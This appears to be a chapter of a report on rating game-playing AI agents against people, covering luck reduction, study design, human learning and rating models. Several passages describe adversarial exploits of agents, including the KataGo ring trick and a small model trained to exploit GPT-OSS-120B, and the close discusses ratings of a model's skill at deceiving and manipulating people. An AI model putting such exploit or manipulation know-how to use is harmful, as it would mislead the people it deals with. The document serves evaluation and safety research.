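Duplicate deals remove part of the luck because both players play the same cards from both seats, so good cards help them equally. If the deal accounts for half of the variance in results, playing each deal twice removes that half, so the same precision takes half as many hands. A person would remember the cards, so a match with people needs a second person to play the mirrored hand. Some luck remains because the betting can go differently the second time. In the Game Arena contest, the models' situations also diverged because they remembered different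 earlier hands.

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, removes more of the luck by adjusting the score of each hand. It uses a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any position. Suppose one card in four would make the agent's position worth 60 chips, and any other card would make it worth −12. Before the deal, the position is worth 0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 12 = 6 chips. If the good card comes, luck has raised the position's value by 54 chips, so AIVAT subtracts 54 from the agent's score. If another card comes, it adds 18. The average correction is −0.25 × 54 + 0.75 × 18 = 0.

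AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the agent's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, if the evaluator knows the probability of each choice. It also averages over the private cards that the agent could have held. The opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever ones the agent held, so playing one hand provides information about many possible hands.

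Burch and colleagues prove that AIVAT's corrections average zero whatever value function is used. A poor value function removes less luck but does not favour either player. In their tests at no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of a hand from about 26 chips to 8. Detecting a lead of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider sizable, would take about 51,000 hands instead of 530,000.

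AIVAT reduces noise more when its value function fits the opponent well. In a small test game, it removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players used the strategy the value function was built from, but only 75% when the opponent called or raised at random. In the *DeepStack* match, it removed 85%. This moved the program's overall win from about 4 standard errors above zero to over 20, and the program had a statistically significant lead over 10 of the 11 professionals who finished.

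The adjustment can reverse the apparent result. The program Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 8.8. After adjustment with AIVAT, its result was a win of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

Such a large change lets evaluators cheat, even by accident. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately fitted value functions to the Pluribus hands after the match. With one, all 14 players appeared to win over 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With others, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost. They conclude that evaluators must choose the value function before seeing the data.

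Kim and Sandholm did not have Pluribus's probabilities for each action, so they could correct only for luck in the cards. An older method barely helped, reducing the standard error from 8.8 to 8.5. Their own method gives less weight to hands whose value is uncertain, and it reduced the error to 7.5. They report that this weighting cuts the number of hands needed by 43% relative to their method without it, but the saving is about 27% relative to simply counting chips. Evaluators of language models are likely to face the same limitation, because a model that reasons before it bets doesn't provide a probability for each possible bet. Evaluators could estimate those probabilities by asking for the same decision many times, though the extra queries would add to the cost.

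### Why conversation is harder

In Werewolf, an evaluator can correct for luck in role assignment because the chance of each role is known. But much of the remaining luck comes from what people happen to say and who believes them. Nobody knows the probability of each possible remark, and there is no reliable value function for an unfinished argument. In principle, an evaluator could generate alternative messages from the agent at each turn, estimate how each would have affected its chances of winning, and correct for a lucky choice of words. No published study seems to have tried this with human players.

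Duplicate deals don't work well either, because two tables that start with the same roles and seats diverge in conversation after the first message. Li and colleagues came closest to a duplicate deal by saving Werewolf games at the start of each day and replaying the day. Even when they changed nothing, 14% of the other players' votes and 9% of the night-time targets differed from the original. They could do this only because all the players were agents, since people would remember the first conversation.

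An AI judge's predictions of human results can also help reduce the noise. The method compares the judge with people on a small sample and corrects for the judge's bias. The share of human data it saves is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) applied the method to people's preferences between chatbot answers and saved at most 12% of the human judgements with a ready-made judge and 25% with a specially trained one. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) had found savings of 3 to 14% with simpler automatic scores. A judge would need a correlation of 0.95 to match AIVAT, which saved about 90% of the poker hands. Predicting who will win a Werewolf game is probably harder than predicting which answer someone will prefer, so for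 now the main remedy is more people and more games.

### A design for 330 player-hours

Suppose an evaluator has 330 player-hours to compare a new agent with an older one, and with people, at a two-player bargaining game. Each game takes half an hour, and each person needs an hour for instructions and practice. The evaluator keeps 30 hours in reserve for technical failures and for replacing people who leave. The other 300 hours could pay for any of these designs:

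| Games each | Hours each | People | Total games | Error of one agent's lead over the average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 200 | 200 | 31 points |
| 3 | 2.5 | 120 | 360 | 28 points |
| 6 | 4 | 75 | 450 | 30 points |
| 10 | 6 | 50 | 500 | 33 points |
| 20 | 11 | 27 | 540 | 42 points |

The design with the most games is the least precise. These errors apply if there is a single agent and people's skill has a standard deviation of 200 points. The best number of games per person would be about five if the standard deviation were 100, and about two if it were 300.

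With two agents to compare, six games each is a good choice, three against the old agent and three against the new one. The plan would then be:

1. Recruit 75 people from one defined group, such as members of bargaining clubs.
2. Choose at random who meets which agent first and who plays which side.
3. Write down two tests in advance: the new agent against the average person, and the new agent against the old one. Correct for both with Holm's method.
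4. Keep the games of anyone who leaves early, and don't test the results until everybody has finished.
5. Fit a model with a skill for each person, and bootstrap by person.

The new agent's lead over the average person would have a standard error of about 35 points, and its lead over the old agent about 37. The study would have 80% power to detect a lead of roughly 110 points in either comparison. Because each person plays only six games, each individual rating would be uncertain by about 160 points, so this study could not show whether the best people still beat the new agent. Testing that would require a separate group of experts who each play many more games.

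In Werewolf, with four people and four agents at each table, the same 450 human seats would fill only about 112 games, and people on the same team would share a result. The part of the error that comes from luck would at least double.

Games between the two agents use no player-hours, so the evaluator should also run several thousand of them. If the gap in those games differs from the gap against people by more than about 70 points, the new agent's improvement probably has not carried over fully from one kind of opponent to the other.

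## Do people learn to beat agents that beat them at first?

People sometimes learn to beat agents that beat them at first. Go players learned a trick that beats programs stronger than any professional, and players at a public event found several ways to beat a Dota 2 bot that was also beating top professionals that week. But experts at poker and Diplomacy still lost to strong agents after plenty of practice against them.

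### What people learn

A person who starts to beat an agent may have learned the game, the interface or the opponent. Learning the game's rules and strategy helps against anybody. Learning the interface means getting used to the software, for example by working out how to send a private message before time runs out. Only learning how that particular agent plays reveals a weakness in it.

The *RuleSmith* researchers were mainly learning the game when they played CivMini, and most of their losses came in their first few games. People can also learn a game from an agent. In 2017, one of OpenAI's Dota testers surprised the professional player Arteezy with a strategy the tester had learned from the bot.

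A second agent can help separate these kinds of learning. Suppose a person's win rate against one agent rises from 24% to 64% over 20 games, a gain of 300 Elo points. The person then plays an equally strong agent for the first time, on the same website, and wins 36% of the games. That is 100 points better than the original 24%, so about 100 points of the gain came from learning the game and the interface, and the other 200 came from learning the first agent's habits.

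Few contests between people and agents test whether people learn to beat agents that beat them at first. It also helps to record how people play, not only whether they win. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) proposes tracking which habits disappear and which strategies emerge as people and language models gain experience.

The main contests in which people could practise against an agent, or study it beforehand, had very different results:

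| Agent | People | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, a pair of agents | 2 professional games testers | 12 hours | People won 25% and drew 6.3% |
| Dota 2, one-on-one bot (2017) | Players at a public event | Over 1,000 games in all | Three kinds of exploit worked |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five (2019) | 3,193 teams | 7,257 games over four days | People won 0.6%; one team won ten games |
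| Go, JBXKata005 | 1 expert | 15 games, after studying the trick | Expert won 14 |
| Go, Leela Zero | The same expert | 9 games, after studying the trick | Expert won 6 |
| Poker, Libratus | 4 professionals | 120,000 hands over 20 days | People lost 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands |
| Diplomacy, DipNet | 2 champions | 35 games | People scored 39.1% (average is 14.3%) |
| Diplomacy, SearchBot without search | The same 2 | 35 games | People scored 22.5% |
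| Diplomacy, SearchBot | The same 2 | 35 games | People scored 5.7% |

### Video games

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III. In a tournament against people experienced in such games, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people, and no pair of people beat them. The researchers then let two professional games testers play continuously against one unchanging pair of agents.

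After twelve hours, enough for at most 144 five-minute games, the testers won a quarter of their games. If a draw counts as half a win, they were about 160 Elo points behind the agents. But the testers had not played in the tournament, and they could talk to each other freely, so it is unclear how much practice helped them. Some of the agents' advantage also came from faster reactions and better aim, which people can do little to offset by learning the agents' habits. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their shots hit, compared with 48%.

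Dota 2 is a fantasy battle game in which each player controls a hero. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes an event where players could try to beat its one-on-one bot by any means. Three methods worked:

- Players lured the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map, until the bot's undefended tower fell.
- They bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early and built on that lead.
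- They hit the bot with three to five well-aimed spells in the opening moments.

Luring the soldiers away is a clear exploit. Using the spells took a lot of skill, so that method was closer to playing well. OpenAI gave no overall win rate for the event.

OpenAI Five, a later system that controlled a whole team of five heroes, was much harder to exploit. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It won 99.4% of these public games, but people had abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won. Excluding those, it won 99.0%.

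Only 29 teams beat OpenAI Five, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one of them accounted for ten of its 42 losses. Luck doesn't explain this, because a team with a 1% chance of winning each game would win at least ten out of 100 games less than once in a million tries. The team may have found a weakness, or it may have been much better than the others. Losses that gradually turned into wins would be evidence of learning, but the total of ten wins doesn't show whether that happened.

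GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that players also worked together, collecting OpenAI Five's weaknesses as they found them. It took 459 games, or just over six hours, for anyone to win. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-written game bots. But the average player spent only two and a half hours with OpenAI Five, though one spent nearly 30. The four days of public matches may not have been long enough for a difficult exploit to emerge and spread.

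### A trick that spread among Go players

The program that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo found a trick that people can use too. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger, which a person would easily see, until it is too late to save the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, the team's record of these games, lists Pelrine's wins over JBXKata005 and Leela Zero, and further wins against KataGo and Leela Zero at settings that would normally be superhuman. The weakness Pelrine had learned was therefore shared by a family of programs. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes Pelrine as saying that the method was "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

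Finding the trick was much harder than learning it, since the research team's program played over a million games against KataGo to find it. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a player said that an intermediate amateur had reported success with it two months earlier. This is second-hand, but it suggests that the trick had already spread beyond the researchers. KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, wrote there that somebody had noticed the weakness in about 2020 or 2021, and that several other programs shared it. So some people had known of the weakness for a couple of years before the research turned it into a dependable way to win.

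Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games from positions that resemble the trick. The repaired KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after more training, a new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.
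- The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42% of its games against it at a very high search setting.
- They built a new program around a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it.

The repairs did make KataGo harder for people to beat. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make one of the new attacks work against the December 2023 version. Another attack, which uses a larger ring, worked on the third attempt, with KataGo examining eight times as many positions per move. A third attack, which doesn't use a ring, beat KataGo only when it hardly searched. These are records of when each attack first worked, not win rates, but they suggest that repairs delay successful attacks without preventing them.

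Professionals may also know an agent's weaknesses before they meet it. Tseng and colleagues asked Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, to play the vision-transformer program. Li won the first game with the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening that had also caused problems for early versions of KataGo. The researchers then asked Li to avoid it, and the program won the second game. Two games are little evidence of the program's strength, but a rating based only on games without the Flying Dagger would overstate its chances against opponents who know this weakness.

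### When practice did not help

In January 2017, Libratus played heads-up no-limit hold'em against four professionals, two of whom had played in the earlier match against Claudico. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that $120,000 of the prize money depended on how well each of the four did, which gave them good reason to try.

Like many poker programs, Libratus had computed its strategy in advance for only some bet sizes. Early in a hand, it rounded any other bet to the nearest of these sizes, so people could look for unusual bets that it handled badly as a result. Each night, Libratus identified bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from those already in its strategy. It computed responses to some of them and added these to its strategy by morning. According to Communications of the ACM, the professionals' basic plan was to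 look for weaknesses, and the repairs kept that plan from working.

The repairs to Libratus probably helped, but there was no match without them to compare. In the later part of each hand, Libratus calculated a new response to the exact bet it faced, which left less to exploit. It also varied its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so the professionals had to keep adjusting.

SearchBot, the Diplomacy agent, was not repaired overnight. Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for its weaknesses. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same agent. For each country, they played first against DipNet, an older agent, then against SearchBot with its search turned off, and then against the full SearchBot. They had the most practice when they faced the full SearchBot, but they did worst against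 it.

The experts' good results against DipNet don't prove that they learned anything about it, since they may have been much better from the start. Thirty-five games split between two people is also a very small sample. When Gray and colleagues trained a program to beat SearchBot with its search turned off, it scored at least 54%, while the champions scored 22.5%. So the agent had large weaknesses that the champions either hadn't found or couldn't use. A similar program scored at least 42% against a weaker imitation of the full SearchBot. The full SearchBot is probably harder to exploit, but it may well have weaknesses too.

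### Why a fixed policy invites exploits

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible move in each situation. If the policy never changes, an opponent can experiment against it. They lose only one game if a trick fails, and can reuse a trick that works because it is likely to work again.

If an agent plays rock 40% of the time in rock-paper-scissors, and paper and scissors 30% each, someone who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%. Choosing moves at random doesn't protect the agent, because the probabilities stay the same. But it takes many rounds to detect such a slight preference for rock. A test with 80% power would need about 400 rounds, compared with about eight if the agent played rock 80% of the time. This is one reason people can find a large flaw in an afternoon but miss a small one for weeks.

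An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability also has a fixed policy, but opponents cannot exploit it. Every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy like this, called an equilibrium strategy. Even an opponent who knows the strategy cannot come out ahead on average if the players take turns in each seat. Libratus aimed to approximate such a strategy in poker. An equilibrium strategy has no such guarantee in Diplomacy or Werewolf, which have more players and shifting alliances.

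*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* comes close to measuring only how well players learn about an opponent, because everyone already knows how to play rock-paper-scissors. People won well above the one-third of rounds expected by chance against bots that repeated simple patterns, but did no better than chance against the three bots with the most complex patterns. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 did better than people overall, but by the end of the games people's win rates were similar to the models'. People evidently found some of the same patterns, but more slowly.

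A strong agent can still have large flaws after training because it learns mostly from the situations it meets. OpenAI's one-on-one bot had never faced an opponent who bought a healing item called a magic wand early, and it lost a game to a professional who did. Tseng and colleagues suggest that KataGo may have a blind spot because it trained against copies of itself, which misjudged rings in the same way and had little reason to attack them.

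Language models are also vulnerable to this kind of attack. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B in a game called Trust-and-Split. The small model's score rose steadily while its opponent's fell, and GPT-5 nano was vulnerable in the same way. The attacker failed only against an agent whose policy resembled tit-for-tat, which cooperates with cooperative players and retaliates against the rest. That policy was also fixed, but it made cooperation the most profitable reply. The attackers were programs, which can play far more games than a person would, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano both played with little time to reason.

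### Spotting a language model and beating it

No published study seems to have tracked people's win rates over a long series of hidden-role games against one language model, or tested whether people learn to tell when a model is bluffing. There is better evidence on whether people learn to recognise a model's writing.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. People who learned the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who got no feedback until the end. With immediate feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per pair, more than doubling over the 17 pairs. People without immediate feedback didn't improve, and they made the most mistakes when they felt most certain.

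A Werewolf game that reveals everyone's role at the end gives players some feedback on who was lying, but not necessarily on who was an AI. People who play against anonymous agents for weeks may therefore become more confident about spotting them without becoming more accurate.

In *Detecting AI Impostors*, middle-school students' odds of identifying the AI rose by about 21% with each round of a match. This could be because later rounds gave them more messages to judge. But the students also needed fewer rounds to spot the AI on the second day, even though the agents were imitating people better by then. The researchers concluded that the students had remembered how to spot an AI, rather than just become used to the game.

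Some of this skill probably comes from everyday experience. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing could identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. In the research it cites, brief training raised other people's accuracy to only about 55%. Two people who have never played against an agent may start with very different knowledge of how it writes.

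People who can recognise an agent may still lose to it. To win at Werewolf, they would also have to learn how the model's writing changes when it lies. If they found such a sign, knowledge of it could spread quickly, since every copy of a model has much the same habits and anyone can post a tip online. But the company might replace the model before many people had used the tip.

### Agents that learn in return

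Developers can retrain an agent between games, as OpenAI did during the week of the 2017 tournament. After the magic wand defeat on Monday, OpenAI added buying the wand to the bot's training. On Thursday the professional Sumail lost 6–0 to the newest version, then beat the previous day's version 2–1. The older bot may have been weaker, Sumail may have learned from his six losses, or, with so few games, the result may have been luck.

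Language-model agents can adapt without retraining if their harness saves notes from one game to the next. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon under fixed names, some for 50 games in a row. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote down their impressions of the other players. They used these notes in later games, for instance by proposing a pair who usually "play pretty straightforwardly early". In the last 30 games, the two players with the best reputations were on approved missions 46% more often than the two with the worst.

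All the players in that experiment were copies of one model, so their reputations could hardly reflect lasting differences in honesty or skill. The agents may have mistaken chance events, such as who had often drawn an evil role, for signs of character. Some did warn that relying on past games could mislead them if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time. No people took part, so it is unknown whether such notes would help an agent against a person who was also learning about the agent.

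People still seem to learn more from experience in some games. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), between 21 and 30 students played each of several unfamiliar games, and the best student's top score was higher than any agent's, including those using Claude Opus 5. After a poor round, people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents tended to repeat what had worked, while people tried more varied approaches. Comparing agents with the best of more than 20 students favours people, though, and some students stopped experimenting in later rounds.

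*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found a similar difference in groups. Over five games, groups of people needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game when feedback told them only the direction of their error. Groups of language models improved less, and how much depended on the model. GPT-OSS-120B's win rate even fell over the course of its rock-paper-scissors games. The evidence is less clear on how quickly models respond when an opponent changes strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models noticed the change within a few rounds in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but gives conflicting accounts of whether they adapted faster than people.

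People can also exploit an agent that adapts to them. For example, an agent can profit by bluffing more against a poker player who folds too often, but the player can then start calling. Brown and Sandholm avoided this by having Libratus fix weaknesses in its own strategy instead of targeting the professionals' mistakes, so each fix was useful against every opponent. In Avalon, a person could play honestly for several games to earn the trust of an agent with a memory, then exploit that trust in the game that matters most.

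## How should a rating allow for human learning?

If people learn to beat an agent, its rating against them depends on how many games they have already played against it. Suppose a person starts 400 Elo points below an agent and gains 20 points on it with every game. The agent's lead falls to 220 points by the tenth game and to zero by the 21st. An evaluator who has many such people play ten games each, and fits a model that assumes everyone's strength is fixed, will report a lead of about 303 points.

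The person's chance of winning rises from 9.1% in the first game to 22.0% in the tenth. The ten chances add up to 1.485 expected wins, which leaves 8.515 expected losses, and the model turns these into a lead:

400 × log₁₀(8.515/1.485) ≈ 303

So the reported number is the lead that matches the average win rate over the ten games. It is close to the plain average of the ten leads, which is 310, and it describes people at about their sixth game. A longer study of the same people and the same agent would give a different answer:

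| Games per person | Reported lead | True lead in the next game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 380 |
| 5 | 358 | 300 |
| 10 | 303 | 200 |
| 20 | 191 | 0 |

Recruiting more people doesn't fix this. With 100 people playing ten games each, the reported lead has a standard error of about 15 points, so its 95% interval runs from 273 to 333. That interval excludes both the lead people faced in their first game and the lead they faced in their tenth.

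The simplest remedy is to let the lead change linearly with the number of games played. If all 100 people start with the same skill and improve at the same rate, this fit recovers the gain of 20 points per game with a standard error of 5.5, and puts the first-game lead at 400, give or take 32. With only one person's ten games, the standard error of the gain would be about 55 points per game, which is too large to measure that person's learning. Extending the line to game 21 is a guess, because learning usually slows down.

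### Ratings that move

Designers of rating systems have long allowed for changes in strength. In Glicko, which Glickman (1999) set out in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, each player has a rating and a ratings deviation, or RD, which measures uncertainty as σ does in TrueSkill. The RD shrinks as results come in and grows again as time passes:

new RD = √(RD² + c²)

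Here c reflects how much a player's strength might change in one period, such as a month.

In Glicko, the uncertainty in a player's rating grows with calendar time. This suits a chess player who enters a tournament every few weeks, but not someone who plays an unfamiliar agent ten times in an afternoon. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) explains that the contest sites Codeforces and TopCoder instead let a player's strength drift by a fixed amount with each contest. A study of learning needs drift that depends in this way on how many times a person has played.

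Glicko and TrueSkill also never use a later result to correct an earlier rating. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives the example of two newcomers who play only each other until one of them starts playing established opponents. The later games show how strong both newcomers were, but Glicko and TrueSkill update only the one who played them. Coulom's method instead estimates every player's rating at every date from all the games at once. It assumes that a player's strength follows a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go down as up.

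On the KGS Go server, Coulom got the best predictions with steps of about 3.7 Elo points a day, which add up to roughly 70 points over a year. Under such a model, a 200-point gain in one afternoon would be almost impossible. Coulom also treated all of a player's games on one day as simultaneous, so with his setting a study that fits into a day would produce the same 303 points as a fixed-strength model. An evaluator can use the method, but should count time in games and choose a much larger step.

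TrueSkill Through Time extends TrueSkill in the same way that Coulom extended Bradley–Terry. Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues introduced it in *TrueSkill Through Time* (2007) to compare chess players across 150 years. In a software paper also called *TrueSkill Through Time*, Landfried and Mocskos (2025) simulated a newcomer who improved by roughly 400 Elo points, and the estimated learning curve stayed close to the true one. But the newcomer played 1,000 games against opponents of known and similar skill, whereas the person in the running example improves as much in 20 games.

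In tests on 2.3 million KGS games, Whole-History Rating predicted the winner 55.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for Elo and 55.7% for a model with fixed strengths. The advantage over fixed strengths is tiny, probably because, as Coulom suggests, experienced players far outweighed beginners. In a study where nobody has met the agent before, everyone is a beginner at playing against it, so ignoring learning should make predictions worse by a much larger margin.

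A random walk also has no direction. It can follow an improving player, but it always predicts that skill will stay at its current level, and Coulom lists beginners' faster progress as something the model still has to handle. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) allows other patterns of change. *TrueSkill 2* (2018) uses experience itself as evidence of skill, along with data on kills, squads and quitting. It predicted 68% of Halo 5 results where TrueSkill predicted 52%, though the summary figures don't show how much of the gain came from experience. In *Mastering the Art of War* (2013), Huang, Zimmermann and colleagues found from the records of over 3 million Halo players that the change in skill over early games helps to predict later skill. Evaluators might therefore learn something about practised play from a short study, but they would still have to check the prediction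 with people who had practised.

### Knowing one opponent

All of these systems give a person a single strength at any given time, and it applies against every opponent. If someone discovers that an agent always believes the first player to claim a role, their rating rises as though they had become better at the game. A system built to catch fast improvers makes this worse. *Glicko-Boost* raises a player's RD after an unusually good month. In one worked example, a player rated 2075 scores 5.5 out of 6, and the boost lifts the new rating from 2265 to 2330. The boost is sensible if the player has improved, but six wins using one trick against the same agent would also trigger it.

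An evaluator can separate the two kinds of learning by adding two terms to the model with a skill for each person:

400 × log₁₀(odds that agent A beats person i) = R_A − S_i − G(n) − K_A(m)

R_A is the agent's rating and S_i is person i's starting rating. G is what people learn about the game and the software after n games against anyone in the study, and K_A is what they learn about agent A after m games against it. G and K_A both start at zero.

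Suppose that of the 20 points gained per game, 5 are general and 15 are knowledge of agent A. After 20 games the person has gained 100 general points and 300 specific ones, and is level with A. They then play agent B, which is as strong as A was at the beginning. Against B the person is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time, but a model without K_A predicts 50%. An evaluator who trusts the person's new rating will also conclude from these losses that B is 300 points stronger than A, when the real difference is that people have had no time to study B.

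If people play only one agent, n and m are always equal, and no amount of data can separate G from K_A. Separating them requires a second agent that is different enough from the first. Several Go programs shared one weakness, so a player who had learned to exploit it in one program and was then tested on another would have seemed to have improved in general.

Existing software can fit something close to this. Landfried and Mocskos model each tennis player as a team of two, with one member for general skill and one for skill on a particular surface. They estimated Rafael Nadal's skill on clay to be about one β higher than his skill on grass, a gap that corresponds to a 76% chance of winning. For tennis players in general, the surface terms did not improve predictions. An evaluator could replace the surface with the opponent, so that "Ann in general" teams up with "Ann against agent A", and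 check whether the extra term improves predictions. That term would have to start at zero and grow as Ann learns about the agent, whereas Nadal's advantage on clay stayed constant.

In some games, an evaluator can check more directly by scoring the moves themselves. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* uses a solver or another measure of good play to score moves in Four in a Row, a small version of Othello and a game about trapping a cat. One of its measures counts how often players find a better move in positions where the tempting move is bad. If people's win rate against an agent rises while the quality of their moves stays flat, they have probably learned how that agent plays rather than how to play the game better. Werewolf has no solver, so an evaluator there has to rely on a second agent.

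### Giving people a chance to learn

A long series against one unchanging agent gives people the best chance of finding its weaknesses. The conditions have to stay constant too, as Jaderberg and colleagues found in Capture the Flag. Their two professional testers first played on one complicated map. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew their own maps, and planned flag captures that avoided those routes. After six hours they won consistently. When the researchers switched to a new map for every game, the pair won only a quarter of the time. An agent that will face people in one fixed setting, such as a particular negotiation website, may be much easier to exploit than its results across varied settings suggest.

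What people know about an opponent also affects how they search for patterns in its play. In the rock-paper-scissors data used by *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, the 411 participants knew that their opponent's strategy was fixed, but not what it was. They therefore had more reason to look for a pattern than people who think the agent may change overnight. Revealing an agent's role and private messages after each Werewolf game, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did with the cards in poker, would also help people learn, but faster than they could in ordinary play.

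Rotating people among several agents separates general learning from specific learning, but gives them less practice against each agent. With 20 games and four agents, each person has only about five games to find a flaw in each agent. A compromise is to have each person play most games against one agent and, every five games or so, play a single game against an agent they have never played before. Averaging the results of those single games over many people gives an estimate of G.

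A prize for winning encourages safe play, while a prize for exploits encourages experiments that mostly fail. Before awarding a prize for an exploit, the organiser should ask for a repeatable result, such as eight wins in ten games announced in advance. Someone who normally wins 24% of games would manage that by luck about once in 3,000 attempts, but a player as strong as the agent would do so about once in 18, so the rule works only while the agent is clearly stronger. A better test is to give other people a written description of the exploit. If newcomers can win with it, the weakness is in the agent and doesn't depend on the finder's talent.

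Players competing for a prize have a reason to keep their discoveries out of shared notes, unless the whole group shares the reward. Shared notes come closest to how a real community learns, since one good idea can reach everyone in a day, but they also make the players' results depend on one another. Sixty people in one shared chat provide only one observation of whether a community finds a trick, so six separate groups of ten would give a better estimate of how often that happens.

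Every study of learning should include new players near the end. Suppose the practised players have gone from winning 9% of their games to winning half, a gain of 400 points. If newcomers still win 9% of their first games, the gain came from practice. But if newcomers win 20%, they start only 241 points behind their opponents, and about 159 points of the gain have some other cause. The company may have altered the model, the software may have become easier to use, or tips may have leaked. The evaluator should recruit everybody at the start and choose at random who begins late, because people who sign up in the final week may differ from those who sign up in the first.

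The order of these stages matters because nobody can reset a person's memory. Someone who has read the notes can't go back to unaided play. So the separate series should come first, then the prizes and notes, and the newcomers last.

### A first-meeting rating and a practised rating

An evaluator who can't publish a full learning curve should give two ratings. The first-meeting rating describes people who know the game and the software but have never played this agent. The practised rating describes people after a stated amount of play against it. The evaluator should report the hours of practice behind each rating, because a count of games alone would miss work such as the Capture the Flag testers did with pencil and paper. The evaluator should also decide before the study begins which games count as practised, and say whether people were still improving when it ended. If they were, the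 agent's rating would fall further with more practice.

With 100 people and a true lead of 400 points, a rating based only on first games would have a standard error of 60 points, about twice that of a straight line fitted to all ten games. But the line gives the wrong starting point if people learn most in their first two or three games. Plotting the win rate game by game would help in choosing between the two methods.

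Evaluators have good reason never to publish a practised rating alone. An agent that people can beat after ten hours may still fool nearly everyone in the first half hour, and a swindler often needs to deceive a victim only once. Someone who loses their savings to a persuasive caller doesn't get 20 more calls in which to learn the caller's habits. Some evaluators may therefore object that only the first-meeting rating matters for safety, and for that victim they are right.

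But an agent has usually met other people before it meets a particular victim. Copies of one model may approach thousands of people with much the same story, and some of those people will warn others, who then know something about an agent they have never met. How much this protects them depends on whether the warning arrives in time and whether they recognise the situation. Swindlers can also share a successful tactic as quickly as people can share warnings.

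This suggests measuring a warned first meeting too. Half of the late newcomers, chosen at random, could read the practised players' notes before their only game. In the running example, the results might look like this:

| People | Practice against this agent | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | None | 400 points |
| Newcomers who read the notes | None, and 15 minutes of reading | 250 points |
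| Practised players | 20 games over 10 hours | 0 points |

Here, fifteen minutes of reading adds 150 points, and the other 250 come only with practice. Detecting a 150-point difference with 80% power would take about 200 newcomers in each group, because each plays only once. That is a lot of people for one comparison, but each would spend only an hour or two, and the result would show how much a warning can protect someone who doesn't get a second game.

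## Can one rating stand for the ability to manipulate people?

A rating only predicts who will win, even when it is measured against the right people after a stated amount of practice. Safety evaluators usually want to know whether a model could talk people into believing or doing things against their own interests. Some infer this from wins, as with the "Deception Elo" of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso and the wolf ratings of Foaster. More games make a rating more precise, but they don't improve its construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

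The step from a high rating to skill at manipulating people depends on three premises:

1. Players win these games by manipulating one another.
2. A model that is good at fooling models is also good at fooling people.
3. Manipulation is one ability, so a model that is good at it in one setting is good at it in others.

A rating could predict wins perfectly even if all three were false.

### Do players win by manipulating one another?

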